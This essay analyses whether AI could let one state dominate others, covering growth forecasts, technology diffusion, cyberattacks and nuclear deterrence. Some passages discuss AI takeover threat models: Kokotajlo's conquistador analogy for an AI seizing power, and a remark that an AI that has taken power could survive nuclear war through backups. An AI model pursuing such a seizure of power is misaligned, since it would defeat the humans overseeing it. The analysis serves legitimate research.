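The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic run only to 2030 and are illustrations rather than forecasts. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the resulting levels of US GDP. GDP rises from $31.0 trillion in January 2026 to $33.6 trillion by January 2030 without AI, $34.1 trillion with modest change, $36.3 trillion with substantial change and $44.4 trillion with extreme change. Growth in the extreme scenario averages 9.4 percent over the four years and reaches 15 percent only at the end.

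In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which is still well short of unlimited digital minds. *程序员转行电工？* (葛, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai, reports that the model also leaves out robots that do physical work and any government response. Including robots would probably raise the growth figures, while new regulation could lower them.

| Forecast | Year made | What it measures | Figure |
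|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, in Cunningham | 2024 | Addition to US TFP growth over ten years | at most 0.07 points a year |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, in Cunningham | 2025 | Addition to US GDP growth to 2035 | 0.15 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs, in Cunningham | 2023 | Addition to US labour productivity growth for ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 points a year |
| Economists, in Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | US GDP growth in 2045–49 after rapid AI progress | 3.5% a year |
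| AI experts, in Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | The same | 5.3% a year |
| Extreme scenario, in Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | US GDP growth in 2030 | 15% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, in Cunningham | 2024 | Growth if AI can do all work within 20 years | 18% a year |
| GATE model, in Cunningham | 2025 | World growth by 2035 | 30% a year |

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the exact terms of Moll's wager. His side loses if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. The population figure includes only humans. Moll has staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Andrew Ho has staked $200,000 against $50,000 from two others.

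At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill if he thinks the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, so he does not have to think it likely. Growth of 12 percent a year would win Moll the money but refute his claim that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely. Even the 15.4 percent growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario might not quite be enough for MacAskill to win, because it would be 14.8 percent per person if the population grew by 0.5 percent a year.

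Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously, has a bet with Ted Sanders that sets a higher threshold and a later deadline than Moll's. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption rises 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in a single year before 2043. Including energy avoids some of the problems with GDP. Moll and Barnett could both win their bets if growth stays below 15 percent until 2033 and then reaches 30 percent a few years later.

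Trammell's own forecast is closer to Barnett's view. He thinks it more likely than not that growth will reach about ten times today's rate within the next 50 years, and gives roughly even odds that it will go much higher.

### Why the disagreement persists

More discussion has not brought the two sides closer to agreement. Asterisk describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 89 forecasters who had strong records and 80 AI experts. They were asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median forecaster put the chance at 5 percent and the median expert at 25 percent. The groups then exchanged arguments, with rewards for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the forecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' was unchanged. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views of AI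 spent 20 to 80 hours each over two months learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

Asterisk's explanation is that people are right not to change their views much, because the arguments are weak. An economic model that can produce either ordinary or explosive growth, depending on its assumptions, gives people little reason to change their minds. Most of what people believe about growth comes from a lifetime of evidence that has little to do with AI.

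Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings, where everything is changing quickly, to an economy made up mostly of other industries. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth theory as possible influences. But economists could be making the same kind of mistake, since all the data they have worked with come from a period of steady growth.

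The forecasters' 2.5 percent chance of very fast growth is odds of 1 to 39, and the experts' 25 percent chance is odds of 1 to 3. To move the forecasters to 25 percent, evidence would have to be 13 times as likely in a world heading for very fast growth as in one that was not. If both groups saw evidence only three times as likely, the forecasters should move to about 7 percent and the experts to 50 percent, which would leave them further apart in percentage points than before. Several years of growth at 6 percent might be strong enough evidence to bring the forecasters to 25 percent. Another record on an AI benchmark would not be, because economists such as Moll and Imas already expect AI to keep improving rapidly.

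## From a lead in AI to military superiority

A richer state can buy more weapons, so the dispute about growth is partly a dispute about power. Suppose two states have economies of equal size, but one gets far more out of digital minds than the other. If the first grows by 20 percent a year and the second by 3 percent, the first economy will be 4.6 times the size of the second after ten years. If they grow by 4.5 and 2 percent, it will be only 27 percent larger.

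Armed forces diverge more slowly than economies because ships and aircraft last for decades, so many of those in service date from before the gap opened. The slower-growing state can also spend a larger share of its output on arms. In the table, both states start by spending 3 percent, and in the middle row both keep spending that share.

| After ten years | 20% against 3% growth | 4.5% against 2% growth |
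|---|---|---|
| Faster state's output (slower state = 1) | 4.6 | 1.27 |
| Faster state's arms purchases over the whole decade (slower state = 1) | 2.6 | 1.15 |
| Share of output the slower state must spend to match the faster state's yearly purchases | 13.8% | 3.8% |

A government can raise military spending from 3 to 3.8 percent of national output without much strain. Raising it to nearly 14 percent is much harder, though American intelligence estimates put Soviet military spending at around that level for many years. Someone who expects economic growth of 4 to 5 percent, as Moll and Imas do, therefore has little reason to think growth alone would let one state dominate the others. The leader would also need much better weapons, or some way to win without many weapons.

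### From a design to a usable force

Digital minds could design a better weapon quickly, but the design gives a state no power until engineers test the weapon, factories produce it in quantity, officers develop a doctrine for using it, and troops train with it. The government then has to be willing to use it, or at least to threaten to.

Suppose a new missile takes three years to design, two to test, three to build in quantity and two to bring into service. If digital minds did the design in a week, the process would still take about seven years, down from ten. In practice the steps overlap, and digital minds could shorten the later ones too. They could replace some tests with simulations, and a drone that runs on a copy of a trained AI needs no further flight training. How far they could shorten production depends mostly on whether robots can build factories.

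Testing is harder in war than in business. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that most of the impressive uses of AI have come from the commercial world, and that war is a very different sort of "business". An online shop can test a change on a million customers within a day, but an army gets few trials that resemble a real war, and the enemy changes its behaviour after each one.

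Two episodes show how much the later steps matter. France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany in 1940, but Germany had a better idea of how to use them. The United States was the only state with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, yet it had only about 50 when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and American leaders supplied the city by air rather than use them.

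### Genius and speed in war

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any cognitive work a person can. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) expects the first state with AGI to gain real advantages in war, but smaller ones than people tend to assume.

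His argument about genius comes from game theory. Suppose an attacker can advance by a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however intelligent he is. Commanders who act unpredictably can therefore limit how much any opponent gains by outthinking them.

Real commanders don't decide by tossing coins, and their habits may make them more predictable than they think. A digital mind could also work out from satellite images and intercepted messages which road the troops have already taken. The example shows that intelligence cannot beat true randomness, but intelligence could still help a good deal against people.

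Weisiger's main historical case is the German conquest of France. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but they also took an enormous risk. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attackers. Weisiger says an AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Against a dispersed, hidden and well-supplied defence, even the attack with the fewest losses would lose many lives and much equipment. He adds that a newly deployed military AI would probably have blind spots for an enemy to find.

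Speed is the more promising advantage. Drone swarms might overwhelm local defences before people could react, and constant surveillance might leave nowhere to hide. Weisiger answers that every innovation provokes counter-measures, as in Ukraine, where both sides responded to drones with jammers and simple netting. Firepower is also so great that no system survives for long, so the rate of resupply would limit what an AI-run army could do.

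Weisiger's point about resupply is sound, but it makes his conclusion depend on how much each side can manufacture. If both sides can replace 10,000 drones a month, better software gives one of them an edge. If one side can replace 100,000 and counter-measures stop 80 percent of them, 20,000 still get through, twice as many as the other side launches. Weisiger expects the gap between modern and unprepared armies to widen, and his scepticism applies mainly to advanced rivals. He also thinks AI could make well-supplied defences even harder to break, which would help a weaker state that only wanted to defend itself.

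Winning battles may also not be enough to control a country. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military strength. He doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and thinks that people who suspected AI propaganda might resist harder. These are serious obstacles to ruling a conquered country, but much smaller obstacles to destroying its army or taking a strait.

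Even if Weisiger is right about the limits of military AI, a government that believed otherwise could still start a war. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that wars often begin when an aggressor comes to believe it can win quickly and fairly easily, often because of new technology.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

While Weisiger compares armies at a given moment, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies which countries grow strong over decades. He argues that they are the ones that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, most widely through their economies, and that inventing it first matters much less.

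Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, tests this on three industrial revolutions. He told ChinaTalk, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that the slow spread of iron machinery through the whole British economy drove Britain's rise, rather than cotton, which histories often emphasise. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts almost everywhere. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through American firms. In each case, Ding credits the winner with training large numbers of ordinary engineers, even if a rival might have had the star scientists.

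*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) made an earlier, military version of the argument, using the effects of electricity on armed forces after the dynamo of 1871 and the steam turbine generator of 1884. Electricity gave them radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and better aiming of guns, but these took decades to spread. It also made civilian factories more productive, so a country could produce more weapons.

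Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But Russia did not match Britain's 1910 electricity production per person until about 1930, so its forces could not make full use of the technology. Ding and Dafoe compare this with submarines, a narrower technology, to check that the Russian navy was not simply bad at adopting new technology. They conclude that countries behind in a general technology do not automatically catch up, because a military has to draw on civilian engineers, factories and infrastructure.

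This evidence implies that an early lead in AI would take decades to become military power, but also that a rival with weak industry could find that power very hard to match.

*Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects several reviews of the book's argument. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure beforehand which technology will be general-purpose. He also says it leaves out politics, although spreading a technology creates losers who may resist. Ding accepts that the politics needs more study and suggests that decentralised countries may adapt their training faster.

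Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion, because it replaces workers. Ding's mechanism depends on a shortage of people who know how to apply the new technology. Digital minds would end that shortage, since each copy could serve as the engineer who installs the next. The need for factories and power stations would remain, as would the resistance Drezner describes. Ding's timeline of decades is therefore a better guide to a world where AI assists engineers than to one where it replaces them.

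In the same exchange, David Kang argues that China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to have an economy of the same size. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's output is still about 65 percent of America's. If copies of an AI did most of the work, the number of chips and robots would matter more than the number of people, and Kang's argument would be much weaker.

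### How long a lead lasts

A rival that is behind can read published research, take apart products, hire engineers, steal files or train its own model on answers from the leader's AI. In this last method, called distillation, developers send a strong model a great many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. This is usually much cheaper than discovering how to get such answers independently.

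On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

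No public evidence settles how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models, but the answer matters for policy. American companies would lose revenue if they sold less access to their best models. Doing so could lengthen their lead if distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, but it would gain them little if Chinese developers would have found most of the improvements themselves.

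The gap itself is easier to measure, at least in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well models break into computer systems. In its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

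Leaks might become rarer once AI does the research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that people in a laboratory can't sell important secrets that none of them know, and that a more advanced AI would also be better at keeping hackers out. This is plausible for secrets inside the laboratory, but a rival could still use distillation, which needs only the answers that the company sells, or buy a robot and take it apart.

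### What a small lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months could complete the transition before anyone else begins it. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

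If military technology advanced ten times as fast as today, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Such a lead is useful but seldom decisive, since air forces still fly fighters designed in the 1970s. At a hundred times today's pace, six months would equal fifty years, and an army from 1991 would have easily defeated one from 1941. But the leader would also have to build the new weapons within those six months, and factories that double their output every year raise it by only 41 percent in that time. A short lead therefore helps most with software, which needs no factories, and with weapons that existing factories can make.

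The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks an even smaller advantage might be enough. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) argues from history that a small force with somewhat better technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a much larger one. He is concerned about an AI seizing power for itself, but the argument would apply equally to a state with better AI than its rivals.

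Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had defeated the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo attributes these victories partly to technology and partly to the Europeans' experience with this kind of conquest, which their opponents lacked.

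Critics including Matthew Barnett objected that the conquistadors owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final assault, and the Incas had just been through a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his lesson applied in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso is his best answer to the objection, because neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese, although Afonso wanted only ports and had reinforcements from home.

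Kokotajlo's own figures show a different weakness. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so about 99 percent of his army came from Mexico. The war looks more like a revolt of subject peoples, whom a few well-armed foreigners managed to lead and then betray, than a conquest by 500 men.

He also underestimates the conquistadors' failures, which he says were few. Afonso had supposedly completed his plan by 1513, but that year he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and the defenders drove him off. A Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese from the coast near Guangzhou in 1521. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast, and only four are known to have survived.

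So the analogy shows that a slightly superior force can win when its opponents are divided and have never seen its methods, but not that such a force usually wins. Modern governments can communicate quickly, spy on rivals and learn from past conquests, and they would watch the leader in AI closely. But they are also divided, and many would want what the leader had to offer. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a struggle between people with AI advisers and people without them, which is closer to the Spanish conquest of Mexico than a war of robots against humans would be.

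### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. He assumes that AI and robots let an economy turn output into more workers, so that growth accelerates. In his simplest version, a country's output after t years is:

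Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the economy's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y(t), so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If the leader starts at twice its rival's size, it will be three times the rival's size when the leader's output has doubled, and eleven times when the leader's output has grown tenfold.

Trade changes the result because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the United States had a quarter of world output and tried this alone, the countries producing the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would take America's to about 70 percent. The United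 States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology, which is how poorer countries grew quickly in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also compete to sell advice abroad, for example to German factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. Those factories would then build the new robots in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose money and its citizens would be poorer for a while. He therefore thinks the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian states.

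The formula makes this look more certain than it is, because it gives infinite output at a fixed date. Real growth would slow long before then, giving the countries behind a chance to catch up. Davidson replies that a leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest could stay ahead permanently. That takes the argument well beyond the next few decades. He also deliberately leaves out war, although a state that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might attack or sabotage the leader while it still could.

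Davidson considers it possible, though unlikely, that a single company would outgrow the rest of the world. Before others caught up in AI, it would need to turn perhaps $1 trillion of factories and robots into more than the $400 trillion of productive capital that everyone else owns. That would take nine doublings, or nine months if each took a month, but he estimates that doubling would at first take about a year.

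### Attacks on computer networks

Breaking into an enemy's networks takes less industrial capacity than any other route to power, and the attacker can copy a successful method with almost no additional resources. Weisiger agrees that cyberattacks are the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November, describes what attackers had done with AI so far. The agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents work faster than human hackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, often on cheap open models. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and defenders could easily detect their noisy activity. The NCSC said that ordinary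 good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point three weeks earlier, saying that the danger came from old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders were finding them too, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne's colleague Dave Chismon nevertheless expects attackers to benefit more for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hacker isn't harmed if their AI agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital can't let its own agent take that risk.

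The November assessment describes what criminals and some states were doing with the tools they had, not what the best models can do. A week later, AISI published a much more worrying result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports a test on a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking. The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

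If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, anyone could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its earlier comparison cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. If they do, the ability to break into well-defended networks will soon be widespread, which would make the world more dangerous without making any one state dominant. The leading state would gain most in the months before that, when it could fix its own systems and break into everyone else's.

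How much it could achieve in that time is uncertain. Weisiger observes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. But those attacks were carried out by human hackers, so they are weak evidence of what thousands of digital minds could do working at once. He also points out that AI has no reliable way into systems that are disconnected from outside networks. The Stuxnet worm did reach Iran's isolated centrifuges, probably on a USB stick, but its makers needed years to prepare for that one target.

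The damage from a cyberattack may also be short-lived. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, operators restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. An attacker would have to follow up quickly with physical force or keep finding new ways in. The leader in AI might be unusually exposed to the same kind of attack, because the more of its factories, power stations and weapons ran on software, the fewer people it would have who could work them by hand.

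## Nuclear retaliation as a limit on superiority

Even a state with far better drones, software and factories would have reason not to attack a rival that could destroy its cities in return. This second-strike capability depends less on how many weapons a state owns than on how many would survive an attack. A hundred warheads on submarines that an enemy can't find deter better than a thousand at airfields that satellites photograph every day. The weaker state also doesn't have to match the stronger one's technology to deter an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment, and that missiles can still run on 1950s technology.

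In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay reprinted from Foreign Affairs, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue that a lead in AI will not let one nuclear power impose its will on another as long as second-strike capability survives. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either government to do what it wants.

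In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy argues that there is a limit to what a stronger state can demand of a nuclear-armed rival. He draws on an idea from the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who will run a greater risk of nuclear war. A government whose survival is at stake will usually run more risk than one that only wants a concession.

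North Korea is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it looks, because it defied Washington for half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006. Its artillery within range of Seoul and its alliance with China already helped protect it, and nuclear weapons made it safer still.

### What a disarming attack would require

An attacker could try to escape retaliation in three ways. It could destroy all the rival's weapons before they launched, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the links between the rival's leaders and the crews who launch the weapons. Or it could shoot down whatever the rival fired back.

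Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and shipping makes the ocean noisier every year. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the search would cover tens of millions of square miles, and a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The researcher Tom Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years, though forecasting that far ahead is harder if digital minds speed up research.

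AI is more likely to help find missiles on lorries, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Russia and China could respond without advanced AI by putting nets over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

Command systems are harder to assess. Hackers might be able to delay orders or disable warning systems, whereas better software does not help a warhead reach a bunker under 700 metres of rock. Some governments have planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if a nuclear strike appears to have destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the leadership.

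Missile defence has about half an hour to intercept warheads that travel among cheap decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation. A navy can practise following one submarine, but a full test against every submarine, launcher and command post would look like the start of a war. Hackers could practise on a model of the rival's networks, but the model would be only as accurate as their spies' information.

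Rivals would meanwhile adapt, though not always quickly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. So a lead in finding submarines can last for years. But the United States never came close to finding all of them at once, and it also faced land-based Soviet missiles.

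### Why 95 percent may not be enough

To prevent nuclear retaliation, a surprise attack must succeed more completely than attacks in most wars need to. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and an attack destroys 95 percent of them. The remaining 15 could each destroy much of a city.

Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding them all, the attacker would need about a 99.5 percent chance of finding each one.

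The searches would probably not be independent, because the same sensors and copies of the same AI would be looking for submarines of similar design. A trick that hid one submarine might hide them all. The table compares independent searches with the two extremes.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten, if misses never coincide | If searches are independent | If the attacker finds all or none |
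|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

Shared causes of failure therefore raise the chance of complete success. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine, the chance of finding all ten rises from 60 percent to as much as 95 percent. But shared causes also make failure worse. If the searches all succeed or fail together, all ten submarines escape one time in twenty, whereas with independent searches the attacker almost never misses more than two or three.

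The example favours the defender in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker strikes on a random day. An attacker could instead wait until it believed it had found all ten submarines. The outcome would then depend mostly on how often it mistook decoys for submarines and whether it could recognise those mistakes.

Nobody could know the 95 percent figure for certain either. Suppose an AI reports a 99.9 percent chance of success, but the president's advisers see a one in ten chance that the rival has fooled it, perhaps with the help of AI. The overall chance of success is then about 90 percent, and improving the plan further will not raise it much. Nikita Lalwani makes a similar point to 80,000 Hours, asking whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's weapons were.

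How sure a government would need to be depends on what it stood to gain and lose. If success is worth G and retaliation would cost L, an attack is worthwhile on average only if the chance of success is above:

L / (L + G)

If retaliation would be 20 times as bad as success would be good, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. If retaliation would be 1,000 times as bad, the chance must be above 99.9 percent.

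Strategists disagree about whether a first strike is useful if the enemy can still retaliate. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, and that a government able to limit its losses can make more believable threats. Better AI would help with damage limitation long before it made possible a "splendid first strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate.

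Automation could also reduce a government's fear of retaliation. A commenter on the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that a state could restore its digital minds from backups after a nuclear war. Because citizens cannot be restored this way, the argument applies mainly to rulers who care little about them, or to an AI that has taken power.

### If military research outruns adaptation

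A sudden leap in military research might not give a rival enough time to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* asks what would have happened if the United States had acquired a modern long-range missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could build missile submarines. In reality, each new weapon arrived slowly enough for the other side to respond, but digital minds working on military research might advance one state by decades at once.

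In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave the rivals at its mercy. They suggest that AI might make submarines visible or missile defences effective, or lead to weapons nobody has yet thought of. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND likewise warned the US Senate of a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was a cyberattack that completely disabled a rival's ability to respond in kind.

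An attacker could also combine several imperfect measures, which would help a great deal, though each would still have to work very well. A cyberattack that delayed the order to retaliate would leave more time to hunt for the remaining weapons, and missile defence would then have only a few warheads to stop. In the earlier example, a defence with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead would stop all 300 only 5 percent of the time, but it would stop all of the surviving 15 about 86 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance per warhead, it would stop all 15 only 21 percent of the time.

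*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a combined attack as plausible but identifies obstacles to the defensive part. The Trump administration estimates, optimistically, that its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, will take three years to build. In that time, a rival could build more warheads, sabotage the shield or find ways to deliver weapons without missiles.

Missile defences have always lost to missiles partly because of cost. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) illustrates this with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. At those prices, a rival can overwhelm any shield by building more missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage.

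Those figures require a hundredfold fall in cost, whereas Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal, and a defender usually needs more than one interceptor per warhead. Pimpale's evidence from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, makes even a tenfold fall look optimistic. Production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of their spending, so if AI made all their research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A larger fall would require savings in production, where Pimpale reasonably expects some.

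Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. Rivals would see an ocean full of new sensors or thousands of new interceptors, and would have years to respond. The most worrying case is a sudden improvement in how well American computers interpret images that satellites already collect, because it needs no construction and rivals might not notice it. But better image analysis would only help the attacker find weapons. The attacker would still have to destroy them all at once, and its rivals could have put up nets and decoys years before as a precaution.

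### Dominance without a first strike

A state might be able to dominate its rivals without disarming them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the state could make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. It might also run deniable attacks on a rival's industry, or spread propaganda to persuade the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that a nuclear-armed state without AGI could still defend its homeland but would lose proxy wars. They note that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine was not important enough to Americans to justify a nuclear war. Similarly, the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

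Even attacks on a nuclear power's own territory do not always provoke nuclear retaliation. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* reports that Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers in 2025, although Moscow had long said that an attack on such forces could justify a nuclear response. If Ukraine could do this without nuclear retaliation, a state with much better AI could probably do more.

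The stronger state can't know which demand would provoke nuclear retaliation. If each small demand had, hypothetically, a 2 percent chance of doing so, thirty demands would carry a combined risk of about 45 percent. An AI that could predict a rival leader's reactions would reduce the risk, but the leader might also have AI advisers to expose manipulation, and a frightened government can be hard to predict even for people who know it well.

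Economic pressure avoids most of this risk but works slowly. If the American economy grew by 30 percent a year for a decade and Russia's by 2 percent, the American economy would go from 15 times the size of Russia's to about 170 times. The gap between the United States and North Korea is already much larger than that, and North Korea has not given in. According to Winter-Levy, sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks have an extremely mixed record of coercing nuclear powers.

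A state can also decline without giving in to anyone. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes the collapse partly to the cost of an arms race with a richer rival, and suggests Russia could collapse in the same way if it can't compete in AI. The Soviet case took more than forty years, and historians disagree about how much the arms race contributed. Still, it shows that nuclear weapons protect a government from invasion much better than from bankruptcy or revolt.

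### Acting on the belief that dominance is coming

Governments may act long before anyone knows whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. The main argument for an American race to superintelligence is that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this assumption also makes the race dangerous. If China shared it, China would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was complete.

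Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The leader might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be close and either side could lose by spending time on safety.

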